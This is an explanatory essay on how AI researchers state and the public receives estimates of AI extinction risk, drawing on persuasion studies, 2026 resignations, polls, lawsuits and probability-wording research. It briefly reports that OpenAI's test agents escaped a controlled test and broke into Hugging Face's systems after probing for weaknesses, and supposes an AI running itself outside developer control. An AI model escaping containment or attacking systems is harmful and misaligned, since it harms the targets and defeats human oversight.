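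A much longer and blunter message seems to have changed some people's opinions. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who urges researchers to speak plainly about the danger, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physics teacher Greg Kestin then questioned and challenged him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked more questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

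The median makes the effect look larger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the event, 54 people chose the same range as before, 29 a higher one and 6 a lower one.

Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded", so 70% is a conditional estimate. They had chosen to attend a lecture with that title, and their estimates started at ten times the median that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. The study had no control group, some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker co-wrote the paper.

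Kestin and Soares found the largest changes among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs and 2 lowered them, though these numbers are too small to mean much. Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. People can learn a lot about the arguments in an hour's discussion, but not how reliable such estimates are, so the newcomers' extra confidence doesn't indicate better calibration.

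In a study led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a danger from AI, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed one victim, and others used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that every version raised concern, but stories about one victim raised it slightly more, by 0.06 on the study's measure. Participants found those stories more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference.

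The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent, was the only hypothetical one. That is mildly encouraging for people who want to describe future disasters, although extinction would have no single victim to describe. The statistics in the other versions were counts of people harmed, so the experiment doesn't compare a story with a probability like 10%.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an AI takeover with their own lives. Those explanations are plausible, but the ranking alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

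These experiments varied the subject of the message or the kind of story, but not how certain the speaker sounded. Researchers still have to rely mostly on experiments about unemployment, vaccines and the climate to judge whether "about 10%, but this is my own judgement" persuades fewer people than "10%" alone.

### September 2026

By the end of summer 2026, there had been an incident as well as warnings. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 3 September, Axios published an interview in which Sam Altman said that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

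On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), Coxon said Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory.

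In the post that spread furthest into the press, Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he heard the same people express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post and many of the replies.

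If Coxon is right, these insiders were at least softening their framing, and some may have been understating their risk estimates, as the hypothetical Ben does. Coxon gave no examples that outsiders could check, and his own statement included no number.

Evan Hubinger replied less than an hour and a half later. He began "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. A decade is more than twice the time left until Coxon's deadline of 2030, so Hubinger could agree with the post and still put the chance of extinction by then well below 10%. By 10 September, his reply had 40 million views on X and Coxon's post had 24 million.

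Others followed over the next two days:

- **Anna Wang**, of Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers".
- **Jason Wolfe**, of OpenAI, didn't know what probability to give "literal extinction", but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current "frankly terrifying pace".
- **Alex Turner**, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.
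- **Paul Christiano** warned of a near-term loss of control, as Chivers reported, and **Neel Nanda** of extinction.

Wolfe's statement is unusual because it expresses both alarm and ignorance, and readers can tell them apart. Coxon also added a qualification, saying on CNN on 9 September that he was frightened by the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent, not by what current models can do.

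The people who replied chose to do so rather than being sampled in a survey, and anyone at the same companies who thought the risk was tiny had little reason to join in. Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" could easily lead readers to think that most AI researchers expect a catastrophe, whereas the median answer in the 2023 survey was 5%.

### Baseless, or marketing?

The day after Coxon resigned, Scribner (2026) wrote in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that there was "no scientific way" to determine the odds. Some people who give odds agree. In August Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", though he put the risk at 10% to 20% himself. Yann LeCun also calls any estimate a wild guess, but adds that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is itself an estimate. Someone who agreed with LeCun and gave nuclear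 holocaust a 1% chance would have to put AI doom well below 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection at greater length. The objection is a good reason for researchers to say they are guessing, as Hinton does, but a weaker reason to stay silent.

In a *Politico* poll of 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September, 26% said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction do so to make their products seem more powerful or important, while about half thought the leaders believed their warnings (Anadolu Agency, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

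Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing that this was "not a marketing stunt". Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic's planned share sale had made them rich. It's a fair question, since a promise to give up shares is easy to make before anyone has to keep it. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity. The posts are also unlike advertising, because few companies would tell customers that they have no plan for controlling their next product.

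Zeteo also complained that these people seemed to have known of the danger for years, and asked "what took you all so long?" Researchers who soften their views to sound sensible may face the same question when they later speak plainly. Listeners can't tell whether the danger has grown or the speaker has become more candid, and may resent not having been told sooner.

### Polls before and after

Several September polls found widespread alarm about AI. In the *Politico* poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who called this "almost certain". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

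Setting that 73% beside the 36% from late 2024 would suggest that concern had doubled. But the earlier question asked about AI ending the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to say yes to. Only answers to the same question can show a change:

| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% |
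| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | "Little changed" since March 2026 | 53% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

The Reuters/Ipsos comparison is the closest in time. Its September poll ran from the 17th to the 20th, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) correctly says that 39% was the highest figure since the pollsters began asking the question in March. But the poll's margin of error was 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin for the change between the two polls is about 4 points, so the 3-point rise could easily be chance.

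The two questions with recent comparisons ask about AI's general effects, so people could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answers to either. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a faster rise in concern, based on a poll taken on 18–21 September. In that poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

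In 2023 conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity, but by September 2026 they were 17 points less worried, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. President Donald Trump had played down the danger, which may have influenced his supporters. A warning that persuades only one party can still raise the national average level of worry, but it may make it harder to pass laws on AI risk.

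The parties are closer on what to do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Support for stopping depends on which alternatives a poll offers. When *Politico* offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% chose a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted to slow down. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

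### Warnings or incidents?

The effects of the resignation and the break-in are hard to separate, as are those of James Hansen's testimony and the drought of 1988. Reuters mentioned both the resignation and the break-in when it explained why Americans had become warier. The break-in happened in July, so the August poll may already have captured some of its effect. If so, the September warnings would account for more of the small rise that followed. But news about the agents kept coming out, and on 16 September the newspaper that carried Anadolu Agency's report of the *Politico* poll also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack.

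The 2023 warning about extinction offers a rough comparison. It was blunter and had more famous signatories, but no comparable incident accompanied it, and concern didn't rise. The 2026 warnings followed a real break-in and dominated the news. This suggests the break-in made people more willing to listen, though AI had also become far more capable and familiar by then.

In a discussion of an earlier poll with colleagues at The Argument, a political magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs said he feared that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue for voters. The discussion also gave the example of abortion, where polls hadn't shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

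People still had other worries about AI after the warnings and the break-in. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. In the poll that Labow reports, about eight in ten people thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers. An experiment could separate the effects of the resignation and the break-in better than any of these polls, by telling some people about the first, some about the second, some about both and some about neither.

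### Executives, courts and elections

Within about a week of Coxon's resignation, Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all called for slower development of advanced AI. Coxon may have hastened these calls, but pressure had been growing inside the companies since July, when more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026)).

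Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump resisted a slowdown because he thought it would help China. In their poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but neither party had gained much from that. According to Labow, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

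Amodei turned the call into a proposal in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asks for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning a company's attempt to get rules that suit it. Critics can make the same charge against stark warnings from other executives, but not against Coxon's, since he no longer works for a company that the rules might favour.

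The warnings also reached the courts. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' statements that AI could threaten humanity. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI four days later over the Hugging Face attack. Because the state's case concerns a past event, it would exist even if no researcher had given a p(doom). The nonprofits' case depends much more on what people said, and it gives company lawyers a new reason to ask staff to say less about AI risk.

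Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. That list omits extinction but includes jobs and children, the two themes that did best in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. It expects the new Congress to be much more likely to pass strong AI legislation, which would still need Trump's signature.

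## What should a public estimate of AI risk say?

In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. His estimate specified an outcome and a deadline, and many public estimates have neither. But readers couldn't tell whether he had allowed for colleagues who disagree, what he had assumed about regulation, how far above 10% his estimate was, or what might change it. A fuller statement would include all this, but a broadcaster would cut most of it, so it helps to know what each part is for.

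### Whose belief it is

In a 2024 interview, Geoffrey Hinton said he thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He found 10 to 20% plausible after taking account of the opinions of everyone he knew.

The higher figure seems to be his independent impression, the probability he reaches from his own reasoning. Aird (2021) explains in *Independent impressions* that such an impression can draw on other people's arguments, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view. An all-things-considered estimate also gives weight to that fact. Aird uses all-things-considered estimates to make decisions, but he is willing to report either kind and tries to say which one he is reporting.

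The line between an independent impression and a view that defers to other people is blurry. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the term to a 2008 blog discussion and reports that the economist Robin Hanson asked whether something he had looked up in an encyclopedia counted as his own impression. The same question arises when an AI researcher takes biologists' word for how hard it is to build a dangerous virus.

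Hinton has to defer heavily to others to move from 50% to 15%. If the people he had in mind average 5%, he must give his own view about 22% of the weight (0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5% ≈ 15%), as if he were one of four or five equally credible people.

Hinton's 10 to 20% is sincere modesty if, after hearing the others, he would use it to decide how much the world should spend on safety. It is shading if he still believes 50% and gives the lower figure to fit in. His words allow either reading. One test is what would move the number. A modest person's estimate rises when colleagues she respects become more worried, while a shaded one rises when the audience becomes more receptive, as Anthony Fauci's stated herd immunity threshold did. Hinton's 2024 listeners heard both figures, so he didn't mislead them, but people who hear only "10 to 20%" won't know that his own reading of the evidence is much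 worse.

Modest estimates also cause trouble when people combine them. Suppose three researchers have independent impressions of 60%, 10% and 5%, which average 25%. They state their estimates in public one after another, and each later speaker averages her own impression with the mean of the earlier statements. The first says 60%. The second averages 10% and 60% and says 35%. The third averages her 5% with 47.5%, the mean of the first two statements, and says about 26%. A journalist who averages the three statements gets about 40%. The first speaker's impression has more than 60% of the weight in that average, because the other two have already partly adopted her view.

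If the three had spoken in the opposite order, the public would have heard 5%, 7.5% and about 33%, which average 15%.

The problem gets worse when only some people are modest. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper, describes two equally good doctors who reach opposite diagnoses. After they compare notes, the humble one suspends judgement and the stubborn one keeps the original diagnosis. A patient who counts their final opinions finds one doctor undecided and one sure, and sides with the stubborn doctor for no good reason.

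The same paper shows how a group can gain when its members judge independently. In a team of five that decides by majority vote, one member is right 90% of the time and the others 75%. If everyone copies the best member, the team is right 90% of the time. If everyone votes for their own answer and their mistakes are unrelated, it is right about 93% of the time. AI researchers read the same essays and talk to one another, so they probably gain less.

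For these reasons, Lewis thinks a person's own reading of the evidence is usually the most helpful to publish (*In defence of epistemic modesty*, 2017). Claire Zabel replied that she would rather hear both that reading and an estimate adjusted for other people's views, but would choose the person's own reading if she could have only one. Publishing one's own reading suits an audience that will combine many experts' estimates, while a senator who hears a single witness is better served by an estimate that already accounts for other experts' views. A researcher can serve both audiences in one sentence: "From my own reading of the evidence, I'd put the risk over 50%, but people I respect disagree, so I'd plan on 10 to 20%."

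### What it is about

Hinton's range has also been given for different events. TechSpot reported that in 2025 he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over" and set no deadline. The Conversation reported that he gave 10 to 20% for human extinction within three decades. Extinction within three decades should be less probable than a takeover at any time, because AI could take control and leave people alive, or take control in forty years, unless nearly every takeover would come soon and kill everyone.

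The blog post *Stop talking about p(doom)* gives this kind of confusion as a reason to drop the term. A commenter on the post imagines two people who both think humanity will probably lose control of its future to AI but survive. One says her p(doom) is 90%, because she counts losing control as doom. The other says 5%, because he counts only extinction, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. They seem to disagree about what will happen, but their disagreement is about whether losing control would be acceptable.

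The post also argues that explicit probabilities sound strange to most people, and that attaching one to an already strange claim makes both easier to dismiss. It says campaigners won attention for climate change and nuclear war without centring the debate on specific numbers. (James Hansen's 99% is a partial exception.) The post recommends simply telling general audiences that AI is risky. A commenter objects that people can reply that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, which is hard to answer without saying how risky AI is.

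Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone if anyone builds superintelligence, dislikes p(doom) too. His objections appear in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*:

- A useful estimate would depend on what people do about the danger.
- Two people with the same number may have very different pictures of how AI works.
- Forcing a rough intuition into a number may distort the intuition.
- Most people who are asked for a number have never trained in calibration.
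- In practice the number serves as "some sort of weird astrological sign".

He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. That question would reveal more about someone's reasoning, but commenters found it vague as well. They asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. Two people who answer "an international treaty" may have different levels of remaining risk in mind, and would need probabilities to find out.

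Neel Nanda, whose estimate made news in September 2026, has also declined to give one. He told an interviewer that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers implies they matter more than they do.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* defends giving a number as a way to start a conversation. Someone who says 80% is ready to discuss what to do, and anyone who gives a figure can be asked why. The writer's own estimate is about 80%, and they admit to being uncalibrated on such things. The post is less convincing when it assumes that people who say less than 1% probably don't know the arguments. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament spent months on those arguments and still put the risk of extinction at 0.38%.

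Most of these objections apply to a number stated on its own. A researcher can answer the complaint about ambiguity, and Yudkowsky's first point, by stating the outcome, the deadline and the policy she assumes. Suppose she puts the risk at 12% if companies continue as they are and 4% if governments enforce strict limits, and thinks such limits have a one in four chance. Her overall estimate is 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 4% = 10%. A legislator learns more from the gap between 12% and 4% than from the 10%. If her warning helps bring about the limits, her estimate should fall to 4%, but that wouldn't mean her earlier estimate was exaggerated.

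Another commenter on Yudkowsky's objections points out that people repeat conditional estimates as forecasts, as many did with the Imperial College report. Giving the overall figure alongside the conditional one makes that mistake less likely.

### Words or numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan to overthrow Fidel Castro had about a 30% chance of success. In their report to President John F. Kennedy, they wrote that it had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*.

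Some institutions try to prevent such misunderstandings by giving words fixed meanings. These are the scales of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and of US intelligence agencies since 2015:

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | Over 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
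| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | Remote | 1–5% |

A 15% risk is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale and "very unlikely" on the American one. Both scales are also too coarse for very low probabilities, which much of the argument about AI is about. The IPCC would describe 0.9% and 0.0001% with the same words, and the American scale has no term for anything below 1%.

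The IPCC also has a separate scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which reflects how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Friedman and colleagues explain the difference between probability and confidence with a fair coin. Most people would give heads a 50% probability and hold that estimate with high confidence. A p(doom) of 10% is more like a fairly low probability held with low confidence. Listeners can easily confuse the two, so someone who hears "10%, with low confidence" may conclude that the risk is probably smaller, when the researcher thinks better evidence could just as well raise the estimate.

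Experts also confuse likelihood with confidence. A 2017 American intelligence report on Russian interference in the previous year's election printed the official likelihood scale, then stated its key judgements with "high confidence" or "moderate confidence" and used none of the scale's terms. Even the IPCC's likelihood words may not have a single meaning. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that neither the frequentist nor the Bayesian interpretation of probability fits them, because the panel uses both kinds of statistics to calculate likelihoods.

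Readers often ignore the official meanings of probability terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers what probabilities the IPCC meant in 13 sentences. Some volunteers could consult the IPCC's scale at any time, and others never saw it. Across these two groups, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, although the IPCC means less than 10%. When every sentence gave the numerical range beside the words, the median fell to 17%. A double negative in one of the three "very unlikely" sentences may have confused some readers, but they also misread "very likely" in plainer sentences, where a quarter took it to mean less than 70%.

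A later study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. According to the summary in Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, people in every sample read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numbers helped everywhere and made the terms' meanings more alike across languages. Budescu recommends never using such a term without a numerical range.

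If people read sentences about AI in the same way, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2% and calls it "very unlikely" could leave a typical listener thinking it is 17% or 33%, about ten times her estimate.

More than 100 experts produced the latest International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. It calls the overall trajectory of AI "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). It handles part of that uncertainty by describing alternative paths to 2030, including one in which progress slows or levels off. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report warns that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control "vary widely". That is honest, and probably as much as so many experts could agree on. But "vary widely"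 could describe a spread from 1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 90%, and these would justify quite different policies.

Wording can also lead readers to confuse what could happen with how likely it is. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, recall the alarm in 2015 when the World Health Organization's cancer agency put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category meant the evidence of a link was strong, but many people thought it meant the danger was large. Readers could similarly take "AI could cause human extinction" to mean that extinction is likely.

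Their own experiments give reporters a reason not to let a chatbot choose the words. They asked nine language models to describe probabilities with terms like the IPCC's, and the models often gave the higher of two probabilities the term that means less likely. The models did even worse at describing how uncertain a number was. Most of the models were small, so the strongest current ones may do better.

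### Precision and basis

A researcher who gives a number must decide how exact to make it. Friedman and colleagues tested how much precision is worth, using 888,328 forecasts of world events by 1,832 people. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider band, as if the forecaster had used words, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became:

| Forecasts rounded to | A 2% forecast becomes | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
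|---|---|---|---|
| The US intelligence scale | About 3% | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 7% | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands (low, medium, high) | 17% | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two bands | 25% | 31.4% | 562% |

Rounding worsened superforecasters' scores so much because those scores were very good to begin with. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, her penalty is 0.0004. If her forecast is rounded to 17%, the penalty is 0.028, about 70 times as large.

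Small probabilities matter most for AI, and the effect of rounding them depended on the forecaster's skill. For forecasts below about 14%, rounding to seven equal bands made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average, but the median score across all forecasters improved slightly. Many people who said 3% would have scored just as well with 7%. Skill at making fine distinctions was much more strongly associated with practice and an hour's training than with education or numeracy, so AI researchers could probably acquire some of it.

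These forecasts were made an average of 76 days ahead. They are good evidence that numbers work better than vague words, but they can't show that anyone can tell a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 from a 13% chance. Even the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels of probability.

For AI catastrophe, steps of about a factor of three (0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30%) are probably as fine as most researchers can justify, and they lose very little information that a government needs. Even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is informative. A sceptic commenting on *Stop talking about p(doom)* argued that such an estimate covers everything from 0% to 100%, but another commenter corrected the arithmetic. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Odds ten times lower are 1 to 90, or about 1%, and odds ten times higher are 10 to 9, or about 53%. That range is wide,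 but it excludes both the sceptics' 0.12% in the 2023 debate and Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%.

A researcher who gives a range should also say what it represents. "Between 4% and 30%" might mean that her own estimate could end up anywhere in that range after another year's work, or that most of her colleagues' estimates fall within it. She should include a best guess too, since ranges seem to reduce trust only slightly when they come with one.

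When researchers explain the basis for their number, listeners can see where they might disagree. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that risk estimates follow a causal path from the source of danger to the harm, with a likelihood for each step. It notes that a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities is an input to such an estimate, not a measure of the risk. A researcher talking about extinction can at least name the two or three steps that worry her most. Budescu, Broomell and Por would also have her say why she is uncertain and whether more research could reduce the uncertainty.

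A researcher can also say what would change her estimate. Her current estimate has to equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she puts the risk at 12%, and would raise it to 22% if a certain warning sign appeared by 2028 and lower it to 10% if it didn't. She must then give the sign a one in six chance of appearing. Her audience can check that forecast in two years.

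### A full statement, and what to cut

Here is how a hypothetical researcher might expand "above 10% within the next decade". The figures are invented and aren't Hubinger's.

> I think there's about a 12% chance that AI kills everyone, or all but a few thousand people, by the end of 2036. This excludes permanent disasters that more people survive. The estimate is my judgement, not a measured rate, and after another year's work I could end up at 4% or 30%. My own reading of the evidence gives 20%, but I went down to 12% because colleagues I respect say far less. I'd say 14% if companies and governments carry on as they are, and 6% if strict limits are enforced, which I give a one in four chance. I'm worried because AI may soon do most AI research, and nobody can yet check what goals such a system has. I give a one in six chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system keeps itself running for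 a month outside its developer's control. I'll raise my estimate to 22% if that happens and lower it to 10% if it doesn't.

This takes a little over a minute to read aloud, which is fine for a committee hearing but too long for the news. She could shorten it in this order:

| Cut | What listeners lose |
|---|---|
| The 2028 forecast | A way to check her judgement soon, and to see whether she changes her mind when she said she would |
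| Her reasons | Anything to argue with except her credentials |
| The figures for different policies | How much she thinks governments can do; the risk may now sound like fate |
| Her own 20% | The fact that she has already adjusted for her colleagues, so anyone who averages several experts may count some views twice |
| The range from 4% to 30% | How easily she could change her mind |
| The disasters that people survive | The rest of the danger; some listeners will take 12% as the total risk |

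She put the 2028 forecast first on the list because it takes the longest to explain, but it may be the most useful part for anyone deciding whether to trust her. She can publish the full version online and mention it in the interview.

She can say what remains in about ten seconds: "Many experts would say far less, but my best guess is a one in eight chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036." Unlike "above 10% within the next decade", this includes a single figure instead of a lower limit, a fixed date, and an acknowledgment that other experts disagree. If she starts with "If we carry on as we are", she should change the figure to one in seven, because her estimate for that case is 14%.

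Stating the disagreement first also helps. If it came last, an editor could cut it and leave viewers thinking that she speaks for the whole field. An editor can still cut it from the start and begin the clip at "my best guess", but viewers will hear that it is a guess, what it is about and what period it covers.
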